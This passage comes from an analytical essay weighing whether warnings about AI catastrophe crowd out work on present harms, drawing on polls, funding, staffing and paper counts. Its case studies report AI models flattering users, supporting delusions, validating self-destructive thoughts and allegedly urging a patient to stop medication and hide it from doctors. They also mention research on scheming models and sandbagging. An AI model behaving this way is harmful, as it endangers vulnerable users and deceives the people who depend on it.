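| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

Grunewald ran the model on 14 topics, and for ten of them the interval includes zero, so the data cannot show whether interest in existential risk raised or lowered searches for them. It appears to have reduced searches for copyright, which Grunewald acknowledged as a possible exception to his conclusion, though he noted that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative, but very small. Searches for both terms rose strongly after the spring of 2023, so any distraction would only have slowed their growth.

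The two clear gains were for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. Journalists who cover a warning often ask an opponent such as Bender for comment, and people who then searched for her name may have wanted to know about the quarrel rather than about wrongful arrests or wage theft. Grunewald's count of Twitter followers has the same weakness. Critics such as Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker gained followers faster during and after that spring. This shows that they were not ignored, but not that more people cared about the harms they describe.

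The model also assumes that nothing outside it affects both interest in existential risk and interest in the other topics, which Grunewald said was unrealistic. For example, a new image generator could set off both copyright lawsuits and fears about machine intelligence. As a check, he ran the model on people who warn about AI takeover. It gave small positive effects, as expected, for Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but a small negative one for the researcher Paul Christiano.

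His fourth kind of evidence was grants. The Ford Foundation made larger awards to the Algorithmic Justice League and to DAIR in August 2023 than it had in 2021. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so he thought these figures ruled out only the worst and most immediate losses of funding.

The last was a comparison with environmentalism, where campaigners rarely complain that climate change distracts from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald did not find this convincing. He thought few environmentalists both care about current damage and doubt the more speculative kind, so hardly anybody would make the complaint. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and somebody could reasonably say it deserved some of the effort that went into climate change. Deaths from it have fallen as a share of the total, but they might have fallen further without competition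 from climate change. The comparison therefore doesn't help either side.

### A finite pool of worry

The idea behind the critics' claim is what psychologists call the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one danger frightens them more, others frighten them less. The Covid-19 pandemic was a severe test of this hypothesis, because a new and deadly threat suddenly took over the news while climate change continued.

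Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus. Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*, found that people's attention to climate change fell as their attention to the pandemic rose, but that worrying more about one did not make them worry less about the other.

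If AI is similar, an article about extinction might lead people to read less about deepfakes without changing how bad they think deepfakes are. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would not detect this, because their questions brought every harm to participants' attention. The analogy is imperfect, though, because climate change and Covid-19 are separate problems, while extinction and deepfakes both concern AI, so fear of one may spread to the other more easily.

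### Polls before and after the September warnings

Public opinion about AI was getting worse before Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Among people with jobs, 30% worried that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. In June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported rising concern about AI in general and about job losses.

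People were already more worried about present and social harms than about extinction. In a YouGov survey about technology of all kinds, 84% of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, compared with 41% who were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, carried out that spring, harm to the political process from AI ranked third and harm to the economy seventh. AI had never been in the top ten before.

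Concern about present harms was therefore high when the September warnings came. If the warnings had displaced it, it should have fallen, but the comparable figures show no clear drop. Quinnipiac University Poll's second release titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, down two points from March, a change within the margin of error. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 39% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. With 1,277 respondents, that rise could also be due to chance.

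These questions are very general. Someone who became more afraid of extinction and stopped worrying about biased hiring software could still say that AI does more harm than good. A better test would ask about particular harms in the same words before and after the warnings. Most polls don't do this, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI is rare. Jobs are one exception. In July 2023, soon after the extinction statement, 35% of American workers told YouGov they were worried about losing work to AI, and the share stayed between 34% and 35% in later surveys that asked the question. But those surveys began after the statement and ended long before Coxon's post.

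In October an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked Americans which of several consequences of AI they considered a "high risk". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% chose the hacking of secure computer systems, 65% the loss of many jobs, 62% people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54% greater economic inequality. Only 33% chose human extinction, so it was not the leading concern even after a month of alarming headlines. Hacking probably came first partly because of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer. It counts as either a present harm or a catastrophic risk, depending on the scale.

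Polls can give very different impressions of how many people fear extinction. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down a Politico poll from 13 to 15 September, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). People can be concerned about something they think very unlikely because it would be so terrible. The 37% who saw at least a significant risk is close to the 33% who called it a high risk in the ABC poll, which suggests that about a third of Americans think extinction is a serious possibility.

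Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Democrats also worry more than Republicans about present harms, though they should worry less if fear of extinction drove out other fears. In the poll that The Pulse of NH reported, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality. This pattern doesn't show that one fear causes the other, since Democrats may simply distrust AI companies more or have worried about inequality for longer, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry.

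The experiments, the pandemic research and the polls all indicate that people who become more afraid of an AI catastrophe do not, on average, become noticeably less concerned about the harms AI does now. There is good evidence of this in the short term and among Americans. The evidence is weaker on the effect of years of warnings and on concern about particular harms such as discrimination, which the polls taken after September mostly left out.

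### What the public talks about

The public agenda is the subjects that journalists, politicians and voters are discussing at a given time, and it can change even if nobody's opinions do. In the September poll that The Straits Times reported, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Few stories about a biased benefits system reach as many people as Coxon's post did.

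The two Quinnipiac releases are a small example of how the agenda can shift. The March headline included the finding that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, while the September headline began with the 73% who were concerned about human survival. The proportions were roughly the same, but the pollsters put a different worry first, probably with good reason, since survival was the news. Critics who talk about distraction object to this kind of choice, repeated by thousands of editors.

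Some present harms remained prominent in politics during the same months, despite the warnings about extinction. Marketplace reported that opposition to the data centres that run AI had hardened in communities across party lines since the spring. In the October poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building more of them. The Straits Times reported that noise from data centres was annoying neighbours and putting pressure on politicians before the November elections. In a March Quinnipiac University Poll, 72% of people who opposed a data centre in their own community cited electricity costs as a reason, and 64% cited water use.

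Data centres affect many voters in the same place, who can go to a meeting and threaten to vote against a councillor. Most product harms are not concentrated in this way. Defendants whom a program wrongly flags as dangerous, for example, are few, scattered and often unaware of what happened. If the agenda is crowded, their complaints are the most likely to be lost, and neither the opposition to data centres nor a national poll would reveal this.

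The best evidence would be a count of news stories and political speeches about discrimination, deepfakes and chatbots that encourage self-harm in the months before and after 8 September 2026. Swoboda and colleagues relied partly on Grunewald's figures, so their conclusion against the critics does not independently confirm his. Those figures also come from 2023, when warnings of catastrophe were much less prominent than in 2026.

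Neither side has proved its case about the public agenda. Search data from 2023 suggest that interest in extinction took little or nothing from most other AI topics, though copyright is the most likely to have lost some interest. The pandemic research gives critics a reason to expect that attention, unlike worry, is limited, and the September headlines fit with this. A brief loss of headlines might not matter much to somebody harmed by a product if the money and staff devoted to her problem stayed in place.

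## Where the money, staff and research go

Nobody keeps full accounts of the work on catastrophic risk or on present harms. The figures come from career advisers, bloggers, companies and a few academics, and each chose which people, dollars or papers to include. Catastrophic risk looks badly neglected by some of these counts and fairly well resourced by others.

### People working on catastrophic risk

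The best-known estimates come from 80,000 Hours. Hilton's 2022 estimate was about 300 people. A year later, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* estimated about 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of the 400 did technical research. 80,000 Hours thought another 800 or so people worked in complementary roles, but it was highly uncertain about that number.

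It now cites an estimate of 1,100 full-time AI safety staff from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The analyst used Google's Gemini to find about 115 organisations, then used their websites to estimate how many full-time staff worked on safety. About 600 people did technical work, and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

Some entries are too high. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The analyst counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, although a staff member there commented that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to governing very advanced AI. The analyst also counted 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study the effects of systems already in use, so the total includes some people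 who would probably side with the critics.

A commenter who does technical safety research at a university pointed out that the list also leaves out many academics who do the same research, because it covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. He expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting. 80,000 Hours also thinks 1,100 may be too low, which is why Qureshi prefers "a few thousand". 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* adds that not all of those people work on AI systems that might try to gain power for themselves.

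The record of one small training organisation supports the higher figure. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, BlueDot Impact has taught more than 7,000 people about AI safety, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. If the whole field had only 1,100 people, BlueDot would have taught about nine in ten of them. More likely, the field is larger or BlueDot uses a broader definition of an AI safety job.

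Effort also varies widely among catastrophic AI risks. 80,000 Hours estimates in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that around 1,000 people research alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and control (keeping them from doing damage if they don't). Only tens of people work directly on preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. A proponent of the neglectedness argument who thinks such a seizure is as dangerous as a rogue AI could conclude that it is by far the more neglected problem.

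All the estimates show rapid growth. The field had a few dozen people in 2017. If it has about 3,000 now, it is ten times as large as in Hilton's estimate. By the logarithmic rule, an extra person would achieve about a tenth as much as at the time of that estimate, unless the danger has grown or the work has become easier.

### The people in training

The number of people entering the field may matter more than the number already in it. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train and support newcomers, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows will complete AI safety programmes in 2026. A fellowship typically gives a newcomer a few months of mentored work. The expected total of 2,300 is about twice the previous year's headcount of 1,100.

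Many fellows will not stay in the field, and some may complete more than one programme. MATS, a leading fellowship, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, but it is very selective, and a smaller share of fellows from shorter or remote programmes probably stay. If half of the 2026 fellows found permanent jobs in the field, that would add 1,150 people, enough to double the 2025 headcount in a single year.

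It is unclear whether there will be jobs for them. 80,000 Hours says that some openings attract hundreds of applicants, few of whom have what the employer wants. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it was looking for somebody to help run the programme. The field seems to have plenty of beginners and too few people who can manage or teach them. An experienced manager may therefore find the field as neglected as proponents of the neglectedness argument say, while a new graduate who wants to do research may find it crowded.

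### Money for catastrophic risk

80,000 Hours puts yearly spending on AI alignment and control at $1 billion, compared with $10 billion on preventing catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion on climate change. Divided among 1,000 researchers, $1 billion is $1 million each, which seems too high for salaries alone. Much of the money presumably pays for computing power and support staff.

Philanthropy provides only part of the money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Newer or growing funders include the Astralis Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year.

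Julian Hazell, who made grants at Coefficient Giving before he moved to Astralis, estimated in 2026 that only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide gave away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He said they were so busy they often had to pass over promising projects. If he is right, people who can judge proposals are scarce, and an extra million dollars might wait some time before anybody spent it well. A donor who takes the neglectedness argument seriously would then do better to pay for another grantmaker first.

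### Foundation money for present harms

In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society, pledged more than $200 million to make AI serve the public interest. Their priorities included civil rights, workers and corporate accountability. In October 2025, ten foundations formed a coalition called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. Several foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, joined both efforts, so the pledges may overlap.

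Neither pledge is reserved for product harms. Humanity AI also covers education, the arts and the future of work, so a grant to help musicians negotiate with AI companies would count towards the $500 million. The pledged money reaches charities only as the foundations make grants.

Even so, the comparison casts doubt on the assumption that present harms get most of the charitable money. If Hazell's estimate is right, philanthropists concerned about catastrophe already give more each year than Humanity AI plans to. Present harms also get other support. A civil-rights charity that sues over a biased hiring program may pay for the case out of its ordinary funds, which would not be recorded as spending on AI. Most of the money for addressing product harms comes from companies and governments.

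### What companies spend

Trust-and-safety teams are by far the largest workforce to compare with the few thousand people working on catastrophic risk. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security. Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive, said his company also had 40,000 and would spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety that year. The executives chose what to include in these figures, and they were defending their companies before hostile senators.

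Some companies have made deep cuts. Australia's online safety regulator found that X, formerly Twitter, had cut its trust-and-safety staff by about 30% and its trust-and-safety engineers by about 80% after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. X still had roughly 2,800 trust-and-safety staff, about as many people as may work in the whole field of catastrophic risk. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the ethics and society team that helped its designers apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

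These figures mostly describe social networks. A TikTok moderator may remove a sexual deepfake, but she can't help a man rejected by a hiring program and has no authority over a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself. The 40,000 people at Meta deal with spam, terrorism and child abuse, most of which would exist without AI. A fair count would include only staff who deal with harms that AI causes, but neither executive gave that number.

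OpenAI made the best-known public promise about computing power. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI kept buying computing power and the promised amount would become a shrinking share of the total.

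OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources familiar with the team, that it had never received the computing power it was promised and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune's sources would be weak evidence on their own, but Leike's statement confirms part of their account.

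The episode supports the proponents' claim that companies under commercial pressure neglect long-term dangers, and it is hard to square with the idea that fear of extinction was draining OpenAI's resources. But it doesn't show that OpenAI treated product safety any better. Leike complained that products came before safety, and a company rushing to release products may also rush the people who check them.

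There is no public figure for OpenAI's product-safety budget to compare with the 20%, and one would be hard to interpret because some spending could be counted as either product safety or catastrophic-risk reduction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the company trains it to produce more of the answers they like. 80,000 Hours lists this method among the ways to reduce the risk of AI seeking power, but companies also use it to make chatbots polite and stop them from giving dangerous advice.

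### What researchers publish

Research papers are easier to count than budgets. The most detailed count is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, covering papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and ethics meant research on harms that AI causes to people and groups. They found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

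Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were on the topics that Silva and Oduro treat as catastrophic risk. Fourteen were about AI systems that scheme or deceive, eleven tested models for dangerous abilities, two were about controlling untrustworthy models, and one was about biological weapons. The largest group, 761 papers, was on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Another 422 were on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 398 were on training models to behave as intended.

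The figure of 28 understates the work on catastrophic risk. It leaves out 113 papers on supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors and 37 on the theory of how intelligent agents behave, which many researchers study because they fear a loss of control. Adding these papers, and three on models that researchers deliberately made dangerous to study them, gives 181. Adding interpretability and alignment training as well gives 1,340, but many researchers in those two fields may simply want to understand models better or make them more useful.

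Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Companies often publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities in their own reports, so conference papers miss some of the work most directly about catastrophe. Still, their count shows that the growth of "AI safety" at conferences is mostly not growth in research on extinction, so critics should not treat it as a measure of how many researchers are worried about extinction.

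None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Eight mentioned race, six of them only in passing. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because they classified most work on social bias as ethics. For example, several studies found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. They counted these papers as ethics, although such filters are a safety measure.

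To allow for this, Silva and Oduro also looked at the words researchers use. Of the 254 papers in either field that focused on race, only three described the racial harm as a matter of safety. This result doesn't depend on which field a paper was assigned to, so it is better evidence that safety researchers rarely think of racism as their subject.

Ethics researchers do not study it much either. Only 77 ethics papers, or 1.8%, named Black or African-diaspora communities. This count is a minimum because the language model missed some indirect references, such as "dark-skinned patients". More than half of the papers about race referred only to racial or ethnic minorities in general. Someone worried about Black defendants whom software wrongly flags could reasonably say that both fields neglect them.

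The totals are approximate. Silva and Oduro gave a sample of papers to a second language model, which agreed with the original model in 85% of cases on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of the paper. One author reviewed 34 such disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. The models agreed much more closely on whether a paper named Black communities, so the zero is more reliable than the 2,182.

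In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues (2025) found a different imbalance in papers by five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly focused on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to bias and other problems after release. Health care, finance, misinformation and addictive features received little study. This supports the critics, but only on research, since teams doing practical work such as removing deepfakes have little reason to publish papers about it.

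The companies' safety frameworks have a similar gap. These documents list the model abilities that would oblige a company to add safeguards. Silva and Oduro found that most of them cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no trigger for a model that treats racial groups unequally. The two exceptions they found were NVIDIA's and Cohere's. They worry that the frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and so which research gets funding.

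### How the choice of count changes the answer

| What is counted | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Which looks neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, including moderators at social networks | 1,100 to a few thousand | 80,000 at Meta and TikTok alone | Catastrophic risk |
| Foundation money specifically for AI | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | About $100 million a year from Humanity AI | Present harms |
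| Conference papers, 2020–2025, narrow definition of catastrophic risk | 28 | 4,226 | Catastrophic risk |
| Conference papers in 2025, all AI safety against all AI ethics | 1,282 | 1,213 | Neither |
| Conference papers, 2020–2025, one present harm | 28 | 27 on surveillance and policing | Neither |

Proponents can make the gap look large by comparing people who study AI takeover with every moderator at Meta, and critics can make it look small by comparing all safety papers with all ethics papers. Both comparisons use mismatched definitions, the mistake described earlier.

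The row on surveillance and policing is a real case like the invented one of software errors in courts and welfare offices. Most ethics papers are about fairness or privacy, and many of these are mathematical. Only 27 are about surveillance and policing, 25 about governments' use of AI and 58 about labour, including the workers who label data for AI companies. The police robots and mistaken identifications that Buolamwini describes get about as much attention at these conferences as AI systems that scheme, so a researcher looking for a neglected subject could choose either.

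The most defensible approach would compare the few thousand people who work on catastrophe with the people who work full-time on harms that AI products cause, including staff at companies, regulators, law firms and charities. Nobody has published a count of the second group. The raw totals differ by a factor of twenty or more, but the true gap is probably much smaller, so differences in tractability could outweigh it.

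### Whether one side grew at the other's expense

Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of those accepted at the ten conferences, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 over the same period and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Papers about race rose from 17 to 69, and those naming Black communities from 7 to 24. If safety research took resources from ethics research, it did not take enough to reduce the number of ethics papers.

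At the machine-learning and language conferences, where most technical researchers publish, ethics papers fell to 4.2% of the total in 2025, while safety papers reached 6.4%. Race-focused papers remained concentrated at the three ethics conferences, which published 55% of them but only 2.5% of all papers. A critic could argue from these figures that safety has become the respectable way for technical researchers to care about harm, and that some people who would have studied bias now study jailbreaks instead.

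Safety research may have drawn people away from ethics, but a typical newcomer probably came from ordinary machine learning, which requires much the same skills as interpretability and red-teaming. The ten conferences accepted about 13,200 more papers in 2025 than in 2020. Safety accounted for about 1,250 of the increase, ethics for about 900, and other subjects for about 11,000. Because the conferences grew, they could accept more safety papers without accepting fewer ethics papers.

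According to 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda was a mathematics student who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree until the organisation introduced him to safety researchers. He now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work inside. His choice of safety over finance took nothing away from work on discrimination, which fits Krakovna's view that the two subjects attract different people. But he is one successful case, chosen by the people who advised him.

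The grants also suggest that worry about catastrophe has not taken money from work on present harms. The large pledges for that work came after the extinction statement of May 2023, and Grunewald found that the Ford Foundation's awards to two of the critics' organisations had grown. Worry about catastrophe may have helped by persuading foundations that AI was important. There is also little sign that Coefficient Giving would have funded work on biased hiring software if it had not been funding AI safety. However, the foundations might have pledged more if nobody had talked about extinction.

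The cuts to trust-and-safety teams are the clearest losses for people harmed by products, but fear of extinction is a poor explanation for them. X made its cuts after Musk took over and began reducing costs, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team more than two months before the extinction statement. There is no evidence that either company moved the savings into research on catastrophic risk.

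Silva and Oduro say that AI safety has used political and monetary influence to draw governments away from present harms. Their paper does not test this, because they counted publications, not grants or laws. It does show that attention went to safety, which is consistent with safety displacing work on present harms, but also with the two fields growing at different speeds.

The two fields are most likely to compete for people who could work in either, such as policy lawyers, auditors and civil servants. A lawyer who joins an AI safety think tank might otherwise have worked on consumer protection. Thousands of people applied for the IAPS fellowship, and some must have had such alternatives, but the programme could take only a small number, so few can have left other work for it.

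## Whether product harms are already handled

Large trust-and-safety teams show that companies spend money on product harms, but not that the spending works. The neglectedness argument depends on the spending working fairly well, because otherwise an extra person might do as much good working on product harms as on catastrophic risk. To judge a particular case, it helps to ask whether anyone detected the harm, whether that was the company or an outsider, whether the company bore the cost, and whether it corrected the fault.

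The cases below all made the news, so they overstate how often anyone notices a harm. This biases them in favor of the claim that companies, markets and regulators already deal with product harms.

### A safety policy that relies on product rules

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, lists the dangerous abilities that the company tracks in its models. In the first version, OpenAI tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion, meaning a model's power to change what people believe or do. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it:

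1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way in which advanced AI could lead to severe harm in that area.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
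5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion does not fit these criteria and many of its dangers need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It left these dangers to its product rules, which it says are the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI (2025) had already described this division of labour in a February 2025 document. A preparedness team studied potential catastrophic risks, while platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, monitored models in use and acted against violations.

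A short list of tracked risks helps the most severe dangers get attention in proportion to their size, which is why OpenAI set the bar high. It said that its other safety work covered harms below the bar, but it did not say which criterion persuasion fails. Persuasion may fail the fourth, since propagandists managed without AI, and the fifth, since a campaign to mislead voters works slowly and others can expose it.

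That still doesn't explain why persuasion disappeared altogether. OpenAI also keeps a second list, "Research Categories", for abilities that don't meet the criteria but could contribute to severe harm, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Persuasion is on neither list. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi complained about this because he thought tracking persuasion had been one of the best features of the first version, and one that other companies' frameworks lacked. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its existing guidelines on model development and use.

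A model that reaches the "High" level of a tracked risk cannot be released until OpenAI judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the danger. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does not block release in this way. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI acknowledged that the models it had in use did "not yet fully reflect" the rules.

Moving persuasion may not have made much difference, though. OpenAI's earlier tests mostly measured whether a model could change people's political opinions. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored "medium" on them in 2024. That was its highest score on any of the four risks, but it was low enough for release. Those tests would probably not have caught the trouble GPT-4o caused in the spring of 2025.

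### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that it supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more flattering. OpenAI trains its models on scores for their answers, and for this update it added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the new score probably rewarded agreement. Together with other changes, it also weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

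OpenAI could have stopped the update before release. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery to back them up and released the update anyway. It later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, staff had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

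Of the cases here, this one best supports the neglectedness argument. OpenAI found the fault within days, corrected it, and published an unusually frank account of it. The company suffered mainly embarrassment, since it had not charged extra for the flattery and had nobody to compensate.

The account also hurts their case. In it, OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing a model's general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users. Researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. In this respect, OpenAI had prepared more carefully for the risk of bioweapons than for the risk that a chatbot would tell disturbed people they were right.

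The missing test for flattery would also have taken few resources, so a large company's product safety process contained the kind of neglected work that proponents of the neglectedness argument look for. OpenAI promised to add such a test and to let problems with a model's personality or honesty block future releases.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company that runs the service. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

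In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle before trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) noted that Character.AI's two founders had come from Google and had since returned. The settlement covered families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* reported that the companies did not disclose the terms, so the public cannot tell how much of the cost they bore. No court decided whether the product was defective, and such a decision would have helped the next family to sue.

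By October 2026 Character Technologies was bankrupt. CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case* described a proposed sale of the company's assets involving Disney and $20 million. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that forty state attorneys general had warned the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. The company also held users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships, and planned to auction them on 1 December. Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* reported that the court, at the states' urging, had appointed an independent ombudsman to review the sale.

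The Character Technologies case shows that a small company may be unable to pay for ordinary product harms, let alone a catastrophe. Families in this case could still seek compensation from Google, but victims of a start-up without a rich partner might get nothing.

The other well-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, saying that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI denies responsibility and says Adam's misuse of the product caused or contributed to his death. The Raines rely partly on strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They argue that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable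 for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' case among them. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, says in its *Case Update* that the cases all arise from GPT-4o.

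Adam died two weeks before the flattering update to GPT-4o. When OpenAI withdrew that update, it went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model his parents blame for his death. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers within days because so many users missed it. Customer demand was pushing the company to keep a model that many thought too agreeable. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026.

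After Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died, her parents alleged that GPT-4o had helped her stop taking her seizure medicine and urged her not to tell her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their lawyers point to a difference in OpenAI's Model Spec, which forbids the chatbot to reproduce copyrighted text even if a user insists but gives less force to its guidance on medical advice. If the lawyers are right about the reason for this difference, OpenAI's firmest rules protect those most able to sue. The Model Spec names protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of its goals.

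Withdrawing GPT-4o may not have solved the problem. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a suit over a boy who died on 22 April 2026, more than two months after the withdrawal. His parents say that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody warned them.

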